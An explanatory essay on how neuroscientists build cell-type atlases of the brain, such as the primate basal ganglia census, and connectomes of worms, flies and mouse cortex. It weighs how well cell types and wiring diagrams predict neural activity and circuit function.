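*Cross-species consensus atlas of the primate basal ganglia* (Johansen, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a census of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help animals select and learn actions. The human tissue came from six donors aged 18 to 61. The team cut each brain into slabs four millimetres thick, froze them, cut out the structures of interest and broke up the tissue to free the cell nuclei, which survive freezing better than whole cells do. They then marked the nuclei of neurons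 with an antibody, and a machine sorted the nuclei into a mixture of about 70% from neurons and 30% from other cells. Because this sorting set the proportion of neurons in the data, the data can't be used to estimate the proportion in the brain.

Next, a commercial instrument encloses each nucleus in a droplet with its own DNA barcode, which attaches to copies of the RNA. A sequencer can then read the RNA from thousands of nuclei at once, and software uses the barcodes to identify which nucleus each piece came from. The result is a table of counts with a row for every nucleus and a column for every gene. Johansen and colleagues discarded nuclei with fewer than 1,000 detectable genes (2,000 for neurons), along with groups that seemed to consist of two nuclei stuck together.

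A clustering program divides the nuclei into groups with similar counts, then keeps dividing those groups until a further split would produce two that are too alike. Researchers must define "too alike". In this census, a gene distinguishes two clusters if it is active in a fair share of the cells in one cluster, its activity differs at least twofold between the clusters, and the fraction of cells in which it is active is more than 70% lower in the other cluster. A gene active in half the cells of one cluster and a tenth of the cells of the other passes the last test, because (0.5 − 0.1)/0.5 = 0.8. If it were active in a fifth of the cells of the other cluster, the result would be 0.6 and the gene would not count. Each gene that passes all three tests contributes at most 20 points, and two clusters stay separate only if their total exceeds 150, which takes at least eight genes.

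Johansen and colleagues took the threshold of 150 from a census of the whole mouse brain, *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023). Nothing in biology fixes it at that value. Yao and colleagues lowered the threshold for a supplementary set of nuclei to 130, which seven genes are enough to exceed.

The program gives its clusters only numbers. People turn them into named types by comparing them with earlier atlases, looking for genes that mark each one, and deciding which clusters belong together. Johansen and colleagues manually reviewed the clusters that did not align between species and dropped those that failed their criteria. The Allen Institute's *Consensus Basal Ganglia Cell Type Atlas*, an online hub for the annotators, lists reorganising clusters into "biologically meaningful hierarchical groups" among its goals. Grouping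 clusters can make the catalogue much smaller. For the most common neurons of the basal ganglia, the program found 130 clusters in humans, 85 in macaques and 132 in marmosets, and Johansen and colleagues name nine groups of these clusters.

Separating nuclei into droplets loses their positions in the brain, so the last step is to find where each cell type is located. Researchers take thin slices of intact tissue, make the RNA of a few hundred chosen genes visible under a microscope, and match each cell to the cluster it most resembles. Yao and colleagues did this for 500 genes in 59 slices of one mouse brain, which gave them positions for about 4.3 million cells.

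### Counting the types

Yao and colleagues sequenced about 7 million cells from 317 mice, using mostly whole cells rather than nuclei. This was equivalent to roughly 5% of the cells in one mouse brain, and they kept about 4 million. Their catalogue has four levels: 34 classes, 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes and 5,322 clusters. To check it, they set aside a fifth of the cells at a time and tried to assign each one to the right entry from its gene activity. The median accuracy was 0.98 for subclasses and 0.87 for clusters.

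That check shows that the entries are consistent, but it uses the same kind of measurement that defined them. A similar worry arose when sparse autoencoders rebuilt a network's activity well from the wrong features. The cells' positions are better evidence because the program did not use them to form the clusters. Every subclass had its own characteristic location, and types with similar gene activity tended to be neighbours. Yao and colleagues still warn that some clusters may not be true cell types.

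The human atlas of 2023 covers more than three million nuclei from about 100 places in the brains of three donors. The Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy* lists 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters. Axios' *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023) described the subclusters as "more than 3,300 cell types", although the atlas team considered them less robust than the clusters. One of the atlas's 31 broadest groups is named "splatter" after how its cells look on a plot.

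Atlases list more types of brain cell for mice than for people, but the totals come from different procedures, so they can't show that mice actually have more. The number of types in a region is also a poor guide to how sophisticated its functions are. Axios reported that the human brain stem and hypothalamus have many more types of neuron than the cortex, which is essential for language, and Yao and colleagues found a similar pattern in mice.

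The basal ganglia census is the core of a package of 28 papers published on 12 November 2026, although a US National Institutes of Health press release, reproduced in Newsroom America's *NIH-Funded Scientists Map the Brain's Basal Ganglia in Unprecedented Detail* (2026), counts 27. The Transmitter's *New BRAIN Initiative phase spawns basal ganglia ‘parts’* (2026) reports 61 consensus cell groups and 1.8 million nuclei from humans, macaques and marmosets. Peter Strick, a neurobiologist at the University of Pittsburgh who did not take part, told The Transmitter that the field now has a parts list for the basal ganglia, like the one that anyone who buys a kit checks first to make sure everything is there. He expects a great deal "will be built on top of this".

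### What researchers do with the list

Strick's expectation is reasonable, because the atlases are already useful. Most obviously, they give researchers a shared set of names. Johansen and colleagues describe a rare kind of neuron that combines features of two compartments of the striatum, the part of the basal ganglia that receives most of the incoming signals. The earlier human atlas listed it as a numbered cluster, MSN_221, and the mouse atlas spread it over two numbered supertypes. Anyone reading the three catalogues can now tell that these entries correspond. The names are still provisional. The Allen Institute's *Cross-Species Basal Ganglia Taxonomy* reports that the list changed again in November 2026, so details of particular groups may differ from those in the 2025 preprint.

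Shared names also let researchers check when an animal is a good stand-in for a person. Most of the 61 groups have counterparts in mice, but some of their marker genes do not mark the same cells in both species. *OPRM1*, a standard marker for one striatal compartment in rodents, is not specific to that compartment in primates, so a researcher who used it to find the same cells in human tissue would pick out the wrong ones.

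For experimenters, the most valuable product may be genetic access to specific cell types. An enhancer is a stretch of DNA that helps switch on a gene, often only in certain cells. If researchers put an enhancer and a gene of their choice into a harmless virus, only the chosen cell type should use that gene. The gene could, for example, make those cells respond to light. Johansen and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from a DNA sequence which cell groups would have that DNA accessible. Its predictions broadly matched the cells in which existing viruses work. For one virus, described by its developers as selective for a major type of striatal neuron, the network predicted that the main target would be a much rarer hybrid type. If the prediction is right, experiments with that virus may have tested different cells from the ones researchers intended.

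The atlases have also produced leads on disease. Johansen and colleagues compared their cell groups with genetic variants that large studies had linked to psychiatric and neurological conditions. For schizophrenia, the links were strongest in neurons of the lower striatum. For Alzheimer's disease, they were confined to immune cells, which agrees with earlier work. John Ngai, who directs the research programme behind the atlas, says in the release that it is already paving the way to targeted therapies for Huntington's and Parkinson's diseases. The genetic results are still some way from providing a therapy. Johansen and colleagues point out that a gene may affect how a cell responds to a disease without helping to cause it, and most of the people in the genetic studies had European ancestry.

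### Two pathways through the basal ganglia

The basal ganglia also provide one of the best examples of a cell type leading to a mechanism. In the primates studied, about three-quarters of their neurons are medium spiny neurons, which are found in the striatum and inhibit the cells they connect to. These neurons look much alike under a microscope, but most have mainly one of two receptors for the chemical messenger dopamine, D1 or D2. In the textbook account, each kind starts a different pathway.

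The D1 cells inhibit the output structures of the basal ganglia. Those structures are active nearly all the time and inhibit the thalamus, a relay to the cortex, so inhibiting them releases the thalamus and promotes movement. This is the direct pathway. The D2 cells start the indirect pathway by inhibiting the outer part of a structure called the globus pallidus, which inhibits the subthalamic nucleus, which excites the output structures. With a minus for each inhibitory link and a plus for each excitatory one, the overall effects on the thalamus are

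direct: (−)(−) = +

indirect: (−)(−)(+)(−) = −

Dopamine makes D1 cells more excitable and D2 cells less so, so it favours movement through both pathways. In Parkinson's disease, the cells that supply dopamine die, both pathways shift towards suppressing movement, and patients have trouble starting to move.

This is a mechanism in the full sense. A census could have identified the two receptors and shown that the cells are inhibitory, but not where they send their signals, because a nucleus in a droplet has been separated from its axon, the fibre that carries those signals. Anatomists worked that out by injecting tracers that travel along axons. In 1990 Charles Gerfen and colleagues showed in rats that direct-pathway cells use the D1 gene and indirect-pathway cells use the D2 gene, and that destroying the dopamine supply changed gene activity in the two groups in opposite directions.

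The account also led to a risky prediction. If too much activity in the subthalamic nucleus causes the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, destroying that nucleus should relieve them. Hagai Bergman, Thomas Wichmann and Mahlon DeLong tried this in 1990 in monkeys with similar symptoms caused by a toxin, and the monkeys moved much better.

Twenty years later, Alexxai Kravitz and colleagues tested the two cell types directly. The experiment required a genetic label for each type, which let them give mice a light-sensitive protein in either their D1 or their D2 cells. Light on the D2 cells made the mice freeze more and walk less, while light on the D1 cells had the opposite effect and restored movement in mice that had lost their dopamine.

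In 2013, Guohong Cui and colleagues recorded from both D1 and D2 cells and found that both types became more active when a mouse started to move. The labels "go" for D1 cells and "stop" for D2 cells match what happens when an experimenter activates one type alone, but they don't reliably indicate when the cells are active in ordinary behaviour. A common proposal is that the D2 cells hold back competing movements while the D1 cells release the chosen one.

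Researchers worked out most of this long before any census of millions of cells, so the case shows the value of a well-chosen distinction between cells more than the value of a complete list. A complete list can still reveal cells that the standard account doesn't cover. The rare hybrid neurons make up about 1% of the medium spiny neurons, and Johansen and colleagues suspect that their role in the circuit doesn't fit neatly into either pathway. They also say that working out the function of another newly recognised group, at the edges of the striatum, will require data on its shape, connections and electrical behaviour, which gene activity alone cannot provide.

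### Recording from cells of known type

If a cell's type determined its function, researchers could predict the cell's responses from its type. Two studies tested this by recording neurons in live animals and then measuring gene activity in the same cells.

Bugeon, Duffield and colleagues (2022), in *A transcriptomic axis predicts state modulation of cortical interneurons*, studied inhibitory neurons in the visual cortex of four mice. The mice could run on a ball while they watched moving stripes, natural images or a blank screen, and a microscope recorded light from a protein that brightens when a neuron is active. The researchers then sliced the same tissue, measured the activity of 72 genes and matched the cells to those they had recorded. They identified 1,090 neurons and sorted them into 5 subclasses, 11 types and 35 subtypes, using categories from an earlier census.

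Only the coarsest of these labels, subclass, helped to predict how a cell responded to what the mouse saw. The moving stripes suppressed almost all the responsive cells in one subclass and mostly excited those in the others. Within a subclass, knowing a cell's type or subtype did not detectably improve the prediction. Small differences could have been missed because there were only about 31 cells per subtype on average, but the same statistical methods detected differences between subtypes in how their activity changed with the mouse's level of arousal.

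Even for arousal, the 35 labels were more elaborate than necessary. Using only the gene data and not the recordings, Bugeon and colleagues calculated the single combination of gene activities that varied most from cell to cell. A cell's position on that scale predicted 70% of the variation in arousal effects that gene activity could explain. The share of the total variation must be smaller. One number per cell therefore captured much of what a long list of types could predict about arousal, which is the kind of compression a good explanation should offer.

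In zebrafish, types were an even weaker guide. In *Transcriptomic neuron types vary topographically in function and morphology*, Shainer, Kappel and colleagues (2025) identified 66 types of neuron in the optic tectum, a region that turns visual signals into movements. They recorded neurons while showing larvae moving dots, gratings and a growing dark disc that simulated an approaching predator, then stained for genes that mark particular types. This gave them both a recording and a genetic label for 1,304 neurons from six fish.

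Shainer and colleagues sorted the tectum's visual responses into 17 kinds, none of which was strongly concentrated in one genetic type. For six of the nine marker genes tested, neurons with the same marker responded more alike than neurons with different markers, so a neuron's genetic type gave some information about its response. Part of the variety among neurons with the same marker may also come from the method, since some markers are active in more than one of the 66 types. But when the researchers took account of where cells sat in the tectum, they found groups within a single genetic type that had similar responses and shapes. Similarly, physically identical transistors in the 6502 chip do different jobs in different places.

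A neuron's genetic type is more informative in some other nervous systems. Shainer and colleagues note that in the worm *C. elegans*, each of the 118 anatomically distinct types of neuron has its own combination of regulatory genes, and that genetic types also match shape and function among the cells that carry signals from the eye to the brain. Researchers therefore have to measure how much a type label predicts in each tissue, and they have barely begun to do this for most of the basal ganglia groups. The Allen Institute's *Human-Mammalian Brain* project recorded electrical activity from genetically identified macaque neurons because researchers knew so little about how such cells function in primates.

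### What makes two cells the same type?

Yao and colleagues compare their four levels to the classification of species, since evolution produced both species and cell types by branching. But neurons have no equivalent of the interbreeding test that biologists can often use to decide whether two animals belong to the same species. Gene activity also reflects much besides cell type. *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia* (2026) summarises a large study of the human striatum in which researchers could estimate people's ages to within about five years from the gene activity of any one of its cell types.

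A harder problem is that many cells vary continuously. Suppose the activity of some set of genes varies evenly from 0 to 1 across a population, and a program draws a border at 0.5. Cells at 0.49 and 0.51 then belong to different types although they are almost identical, while cells at 0.51 and 0.99 share a type. Bugeon and colleagues found that two of their subtypes lay on a continuum with a "somewhat arbitrary" border between them, and that a cell's position on it predicted its response to arousal better than its subtype did. This doesn't mean that all types are arbitrary. The Allen Institute for Brain Science describes the basal ganglia as having gradients of gene activity on top of discrete compartments, so a good catalogue would have to record both.

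Researchers also disagree about which properties should count. Verasztó, Roussel and colleagues (2026) argue in *A multimodal spatial atlas of transcriptomic, morphological, and electrophysiological cell type densities* that brain modellers need to know the distribution of cell types defined by gene expression, shape and electrical behaviour together, and that existing atlases do not provide this.

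Even within genetics, the choice of measurement can change how cells are grouped. When Johansen and colleagues grouped medium spiny neurons by the activity of all the genes they could compare across species, the main division among the ordinary D1 and D2 cells was between the upper and lower striatum. When they used only the genes that regulate other genes, the main division was between D1 and D2. When they looked at which stretches of DNA were open, the D1 and D2 cells were hard to tell apart. Researchers know from the tracing and stimulation experiments that the distinction between D1 and D2 cells, which underlies the two pathways, matters.

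## Complete wiring diagrams compared with measured activity

The two pathways through the basal ganglia made sense only after anatomists had traced where each type of cell sends its signals. A connectome maps these connections for every neuron in a piece of tissue or, for a few small animals, in the whole nervous system. Some neuroscientists expect a great deal from such maps. *Discovering Brain Mechanisms Using Network Analysis and Causal Modeling*, a philosophy paper that questions whether a connectome will be enough, cites the claim that a full map would reveal how the human brain "makes us who we are". Researchers can test more modest versions of this hope by comparing wiring with activity in the same species and, in one case, in the same animal.

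### How researchers reconstruct a connectome

A light microscope can't resolve synapses or the thinnest branches of neurons, so mapping them takes an electron microscope and extremely thin slices of tissue. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how this was done for about a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. Over 12 days, a machine cut the tissue into 27,972 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick, while people watched it in shifts around the clock. Five microscopes then photographed the slices for about six months. Software aligned the images, marked which parts belonged to the same cell, found the synapses and identified the cells on either side of each synapse.

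People then have to correct the output of the software, which sometimes merges two cells and often breaks one cell into pieces. Axons are the hardest to correct because they are long and thin. A single axon in the mouse tissue needed between 100 and 1,000 corrections, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 axon extensions a week.

A connectome lists which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. It usually doesn't show whether a connection excites or inhibits the receiving cell. A loop of three neurons, for example, has eight possible patterns of excitation and inhibition. A change that travels round the loop reinforces itself if an even number of the connections are inhibitory and opposes itself if the number is odd, so the same wiring can amplify a signal or damp it.

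*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) lists other things that a wiring diagram omits. Anatomy gives only a rough idea of how strong a connection is, and it doesn't show how quickly the connection acts or how experience has changed it. It also leaves out chemicals that neurons release outside synapses. A wiring diagram doesn't specify how each neuron turns its inputs into an output either. The chip's netlist was enough to simulate the chip because every transistor follows the same known rule, but neurons differ from one another.

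Conversely, recordings without a complete map may not reveal how a circuit is wired. In *Understanding Brains*, the neurobiologist Eve Marder recalls studying three kinds of neuron in a lobster's stomach circuit with Judith Eisen in the early 1980s. They found to their "horror" that nine different wiring diagrams fitted their recordings. To find the right one, they had to inactivate neurons singly and in pairs. Marder has long considered a connectivity diagram absolutely necessary for understanding a circuit, but this does not imply that the diagram alone explains it.

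### The worm's 302 neurons

Neuroscientists have had the longest time to learn from the map of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent worm one millimetre long. *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) describes how the biologist Sydney Brenner looked for an animal with interesting behaviour, convenient genetics and a nervous system small enough to map completely. John White joined the project in 1969 and built a computer system for tracing neurons, but the machine had only 64 kilobytes of memory and never worked well enough. Eileen Southgate and White therefore traced the neurons by hand, writing coloured numbers on large prints. They published the map with Brenner and the microscopist Nichol Thomson in 1986. It combined images of several worms and contained 302 neurons, about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions with muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links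 between cells.

The map quickly helped explain how the worm responds to touch. The worm backs away if an experimenter strokes its head with an eyebrow hair, and moves forward if the hair touches its tail. Electron micrographs showed a few neurons just under the skin with unusually large filaments inside them, which suggested that they might detect touch. The ones in the head connected to the circuit for backward movement, and the ones in the tail to the circuit for forward movement. Martin Chalfie and John Sulston then killed the suspected touch neurons with a laser, and the worms stopped responding to a gentle stroke.

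This is close to an ideal use of a catalogue, because the wiring suggested a mechanism and an intervention confirmed it. It helped that the path from skin to muscle is short and that researchers knew what the circuit was for. But they learned some of the neurons' roles from laser experiments rather than from the wiring diagram. *Mechanosensory molecules and circuits in C. elegans* reports that one of the six gentle-touch neurons, PVM, responds to touch but is neither necessary nor sufficient for the escape response.

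Emmons notes that circuits for other behaviours proved harder to identify. One difficulty is that the same neuron can take part in several circuits. *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans* (DiLoreto, Chute and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of ASH, a sensory neuron that responds to touch on the nose, harmful chemicals and very salty or sugary surroundings. A touch activates ASH weakly, and the neurons it connects to respond mainly through one kind of receptor. Very salty or sugary surroundings activate it more strongly and bring in a second kind of receptor, although the wiring is the same.

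Sensing gentle touch on the nose also depends on how neurons combine their signals. Chatzigeorgiou and Schafer (2011), in *Lateral Facilitation between Primary Mechanosensory Neurons Controls Nose Touch Perception*, recorded activity in live worms and found that certain pain-sensing neurons respond to gentle touch only when they also receive signals from neighbouring touch neurons through gap junctions. The network therefore works as a coincidence detector, responding when several of its neurons are activated together. The 1986 map included gap junctions, but researchers needed recordings to establish what this group of them does.

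### Stimulating the worm's neurons one at a time

Randi and colleagues made the most direct comparison so far between the worm's wiring and the signals that travel through it. They engineered worms in which every neuron contained one protein that activates the cell in response to light and another that glows when the cell is active. Coloured markers helped them identify each neuron. They immobilised a worm, aimed a 0.3- or 0.5-second pulse of light at one neuron, and recorded the activity of the others throughout the head. They repeated the stimulation every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes, usually choosing the neuron at random.

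The researchers measured 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons across 113 worms, or 66% of the possible pairs in the head. Of these, 1,310 (about 6%) passed a strict test for a reliable response. At least 11% of those responses were inhibitory. The test counts signals that arrive by any route, so a responding neuron need not be directly connected to the stimulated one.

Anatomy partly predicted activity. Directly connected neurons were more likely to respond to each other than neurons several steps apart, but a large share of the directly connected pairs reliably showed no response.

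Counting synapses is a crude way to predict a response that can travel along many routes, so Randi and colleagues also ran a simulation on the connectome. They set the strength of each connection from its synapse count, estimated its sign from gene activity and calculated how a signal would spread. They then compared the predicted responses ŷ with the measured responses y, using

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

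where ȳ is the average measured response. A perfect prediction gives 1. The simulation scored below zero, which means that assigning the average response to every pair would have been more accurate. This was after rescaling the simulation's output by whatever factor suited it best. Pairs with large predicted responses did tend to have larger real ones, so the map was of some use, but it was a poor guide to the size of any particular response.

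The simulation's poor agreement with the measurements has at least two possible explanations. The simulation might have had the right connections but the wrong strengths and signs, or signals might travel by routes that the map doesn't show. To test the first explanation, Randi and colleagues fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements, using only the connections in the map. The agreement improved but remained poor.

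To test the second, they studied 18 worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31* that impairs the release of dense-core vesicles. These small packets often contain neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids that can drift between cells and act on neurons with no synapse from the sender. The mutants had a smaller share of responding pairs than normal worms, and their responses agreed better with the anatomy. Signalling outside synapses therefore accounts for part of the gap, but not all of it, since the agreement was still poor in the mutants.

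The clearest case is the neuron RID, which has few and weak outgoing connections. The simulation predicted that three kinds of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, would not respond to it. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but their responses were weak or absent in the mutants. All three have receptors for neuropeptides that RID produces, and the shortest wired routes to them depend on single synapses that appear in only one of four mapped worms. A wider search found 53 neuron pairs that reliably responded in normal worms and reliably did not in mutants.

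The measured signals also predicted which neurons tend to be active together in a worm that nobody is stimulating, although Randi and colleagues had not used this activity to derive the signals. Synapse counts predicted these correlations badly, the anatomical simulation did better, and a model built from the measured responses did best. The best version of that model drove only six neurons, which the researchers chose to give the closest match, but they chose the driven neurons in the anatomical simulation the same way.

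The atlas also has weaknesses. The engineered worms moved at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second, against 0.15 for normal ones, so their signals may differ too. Responses to the same stimulus varied between trials, sometimes in sign. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* likewise stresses that one anatomical network can support different patterns of activity, depending on the animal's state. The anatomical simulation also rested on assumptions about timing and cell behaviour that may be wrong. But the silent connections and the responses to RID don't depend on that simulation, and they are enough to show that the synaptic map is missing something important.

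### Adding a map of chemical signals

In *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) built a second map of the same 302 neurons to add a layer missing from the first. They started with a laboratory screen of more than 55,000 combinations of neuropeptides and receptors and kept 92 gene pairs in which the peptide activates the receptor at a low concentration. They then drew a connection from one neuron to another if the first makes the peptide, the second makes the receptor and both have branches in the same part of the body. A stricter version required branches in the same bundle of nerve fibres.

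The neuropeptide map is much denser than the wiring diagram. Synapses connect about 2.5% of all possible pairs of neurons, while neuropeptides could connect 34% in the strict version of the map and 44% in the looser one. The neuropeptide map also changes which neurons look isolated. The neurons of the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, form a nearly separate network in the wiring diagram, but each type receives at least 90% of its possible peptide signals from outside the pharynx. A pair of neurons called CAN has no chemical synapses, yet it exchanges peptide signals with much of the nervous system.

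Of the worm's roughly 2,300 synaptically connected pairs of neurons, 1,522, or about two-thirds, could also communicate by peptide, partly because neurons with a synapse between them necessarily run close together. Synapses may therefore be only some of the channels even between pairs on the original map. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues describe the overlap between the maps as modest because those 1,522 pairs are only about 5% of the pairs in the strict peptide map.

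The second map helps explain results such as RID's, but it only lists possible signals. It doesn't show when a neuron releases a peptide, how much reaches the receptor or what happens next. It also allows nearly half of all possible connections, so it rules out too little to support precise predictions on its own.

### Two complete flies

Fruit flies have several hundred times as many neurons as the worm. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps the brain of an adult female, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. Proofreading took about 33 person-years. The map has no electrical synapses because the images were not sharp enough to identify them. Software predicted which chemical messenger each neuron releases, and the researchers then assumed that acetylcholine excites while GABA and glutamate inhibit. The map's excitatory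 and inhibitory labels therefore depend on both the prediction and the assumption, though they are probably right in most cases.

The 54.5 million synapses are also fewer than half of the roughly 130 million that the software detected. Most of the rest end on tiny twigs that nobody has reattached to a neuron. To avoid false connections, Dorkenwald and colleagues count two neurons as connected only if they share at least five synapses. The map is therefore much more reliable for strong connections than for weak ones. If each real synapse had a 40% chance of appearing on the map, independently of the others, a pair with 20 synapses would pass the threshold about 95% of the time, but a pair with 10 only about 37% of the time.

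The first complete map of a male fly's nervous system followed in *Cell* in September 2026, covering both the brain and the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. It contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an announcement from MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory that also produced the worm map. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) calls it the largest brain map to date, although the piece of mouse cortex contains more detected synapses. In June, Scientific Frontline's *Complete Fruit Fly Connectome Mapped* (2026) had reported an earlier map joining an adult fly's brain to its nerve cord, from a team led by Harvard and Princeton.

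Comparing two brains can help show which details matter. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compared the female brain with an earlier partial map and found that strong connections were largely the same, but the number of synapses in a connection varied a surprising amount, even between the two halves of one brain. An explanation of fly behaviour that depended on exact synapse counts would therefore apply to only one fly.

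The comparison between the sexes is more revealing, because males and females respond differently to the same stimuli. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the male map, reports 262 types of neuron found only in males, 69 found only in females and 114 that differ in shape between the sexes. These types are concentrated in the higher centres of the brain, while the sensory and motor neurons are mostly shared. In several places, the wiring sends the same sensory information to different circuits in males and females. In the final figures from MRC LMB, just under 5% of the neurons in the male brain are male-specific or differ between the sexes, but 12% have different wiring.

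Such a pattern would have been nearly impossible to find one cell at a time. It narrows the search for what causes differences in behaviour, but it doesn't show what the differing circuits compute. Berg and colleagues treat many of their results as suggestions for experiments. For example, one neuron that sends signals down to the nerve cord inhibits another that receives similar information about smell and vision. They propose that the two neurons control opposing actions, and note that genetic tools for testing this already exist.

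### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

In 1979 Francis Crick said it was impossible to get the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue and the firing of all its neurons. Bae and colleagues have come fairly close. They recorded about 76,000 neurons in four visual areas while a mouse watched videos, and then cut up the tissue to map its wiring. The wiring data cover more than 200,000 cells and 524 million synapses. Experts matched 15,439 neurons in the electron microscope images to their recorded activity by comparing the positions of cells and blood vessels. The main gap is in the axons, because people had proofread only 1,433 of them by September 2024.

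In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) used these data to ask which cells connect. They studied 148 neurons with proofread axons and 4,811 recorded neurons that receive synapses from them. To measure how similarly two neurons respond, they trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's activity from video, then correlated the two neurons' predicted responses to 250 new clips.

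Connected neurons might respond alike because nearby neurons do. Ding and colleagues therefore compared connected pairs with two other groups: pairs in which the axon of one neuron passed within five micrometres of the other's dendrite (a receiving branch) without forming a synapse, and pairs in the same region that never came so close. Connected pairs responded most alike, followed by the close but unconnected pairs and then the rest. This "like-to-like" rule held within and between visual areas. At the level of individual synapses, a preference for similar visual features predicted which neurons were connected, but responding to the same part of the visual field did not.

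The rule is real but leaves most of the wiring unexplained. Within the primary visual cortex, there was only about one synapse for every millimetre that an axon and a dendrite ran close together, so most possible connections never form, including many between similar neurons. The correlation between similarity and synapse size was 0.032, so similarity accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in size. All the data come from one mouse. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* later confirmed the rule with different measures of similarity on 706 connected pairs, but these were from the same mouse.

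It is also unclear what the like-to-like rule does for the mouse. Ding and colleagues trained a small artificial network to classify images and found that it developed like-to-like connections. Removing those connections harmed its performance more than removing random ones of equal strength. This makes it more plausible that like-to-like connections are useful in the mouse, but nobody has done the equivalent experiment in mice.

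### The fly's compass

The best example of wiring explaining a computation comes from the circuit that keeps track of which way a fly is facing. The theory came first and concerned rats, which have neurons that fire when the head points in a particular direction. In the mid-1990s, William Skaggs and colleagues, and separately Kechen Zhang, proposed how a network could maintain such a signal. Imagine the neurons arranged in a ring by preferred direction. Each one excites those with similar preferences and inhibits those with different ones. A simple version sets the connection between neurons that prefer directions θ and θ′ to

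w = −J₀ + J₁ cos(θ − θ′)

If J₀ is 1 and J₁ is 3, the connection strength is +2 between neurons with the same preference, about +1.1 at 45 degrees, −1 at 90 degrees and −4 at 180 degrees. Activity then gathers into a single bump. Because the connections depend only on the difference between two directions, the bump can rest equally well anywhere on the ring and stay there in the dark. To make the bump follow a turn, the theory includes two more groups of neurons, one active in left turns and one in right turns. Each group receives the bump and sends it back slightly displaced, which pushes the bump round the ring.

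In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman recorded neurons in a doughnut-shaped structure in the fly's brain and saw one bump of activity that moved round as the fly turned and persisted in darkness. Two years later, Sung Soo Kim and colleagues used light to create a second bump elsewhere on the ring. The original bump disappeared and the circuit maintained the new one, as the theory predicts. Other groups identified neurons that shift the bump when the fly turns.

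Electron microscope maps published in 2020 and 2021 then showed that the compass neurons connect to two groups of turning neurons. The two groups send their signals back to the ring displaced by roughly an eighth of a circle in opposite directions, which is the displacement the theorists had needed.

The theory identified the displacement as the important feature among the map's thousands of connections and explained why a circuit would have it. The theory requires a ring in the pattern of connections, but the ring need not be visible in the tissue, so researchers were lucky that the fly's is visible as a doughnut. The recordings were needed to show what the bump represents, because the same wiring could track any circular quantity.

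A theory of this kind allows many arrangements of cells. The map showed which one a real brain uses by identifying the neurons that supply the excitation, the inhibition and the displacement. It couldn't show which landmarks correspond to which directions, because the connections from visual neurons to the compass change with experience. Randi and colleagues cite this circuit as an example of changes that anatomy misses.

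The map also raised a problem for the theorists, who had generally assumed that a ring needs many neurons to hold every direction equally well. The fly has only about 50 compass neurons. In 2024 Marcella Noorman and colleagues showed mathematically that even a very small ring can hold every direction equally well if the strengths of its connections are precisely tuned. Synapse counts are too rough a measure of strength to show whether the fly's connections are tuned that precisely.

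## Simulations built from wiring diagrams

As with the fly's compass, anyone who tries to simulate a connectome needs numbers that the map doesn't supply. The usual starting point is an equation for each neuron's firing rate r:

τᵢ drᵢ/dt = −rᵢ + gᵢ[Σⱼ wᵢⱼrⱼ + Iᵢ − θᵢ]₊

Like an artificial neuron with ReLU, neuron i takes a weighted sum of its inputs and sets a negative result to zero. The weights w are positive for excitation and negative for inhibition, I is any input from outside the network, θ is a threshold, and the gain g multiplies the result. The neuron's firing rate then moves towards that value, faster when the time constant τ is smaller. A connectome gives a rough estimate of the weights but not the gains, thresholds or time constants. For the female fly's brain, that leaves more than 400,000 unknown numbers.

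The unknown numbers can change what a circuit does. Suppose two neurons inhibit each other with weight 1, receive the same input I and have thresholds of zero. They settle when

r₁ = g[I − r₂]₊ and r₂ = g[I − r₁]₊

With a gain of 0.5, both neurons settle at I/3, because 0.5(I − I/3) = I/3. With a gain of 2, any small difference between them grows until one fires at 2I and the other is silent. The active neuron receives no inhibition, so its rate is 2(I − 0), while the silent one receives more inhibition than input. The low-gain pair can compare two quantities, because a small difference between the inputs produces an equal difference between the rates. The high-gain pair can select one neuron and keep it active after the difference that selected it is gone. A connectome would show the same two neurons and the same two connections in both cases.

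Some wiring diagrams narrow down what a circuit computes much more than others. Talpir and Schneidman (2026), in *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, took all 4,096 ways to wire four artificial neurons and trained each one on all 65,536 functions that turn four yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output. Some wirings could compute nearly every function, so a diagram of one of them reveals almost nothing about which function a circuit computes. Others could compute very few, so the diagram alone rules out most functions. The versatile wirings tended to contain loops of two or three neurons, and mutual inhibition is a loop of two. However, every weight could be set freely during training, whereas a connectome provides at least a rough idea of the weights.

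### Many settings, one rhythm

The reverse problem is that very different settings can produce the same activity. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder showed this in 2004 with a three-cell model of the lobster stomach circuit that Marder had earlier found so hard to map. The circuit makes three kinds of neuron fire repeatedly in a fixed order. The researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of the model, varying the strengths of the synapses and the electrical properties of the cells. About 450,000 versions, roughly 2%, met all the researchers' criteria for a realistic rhythm. Some of these had nearly indistinguishable rhythms although their synapses and cells differed widely.

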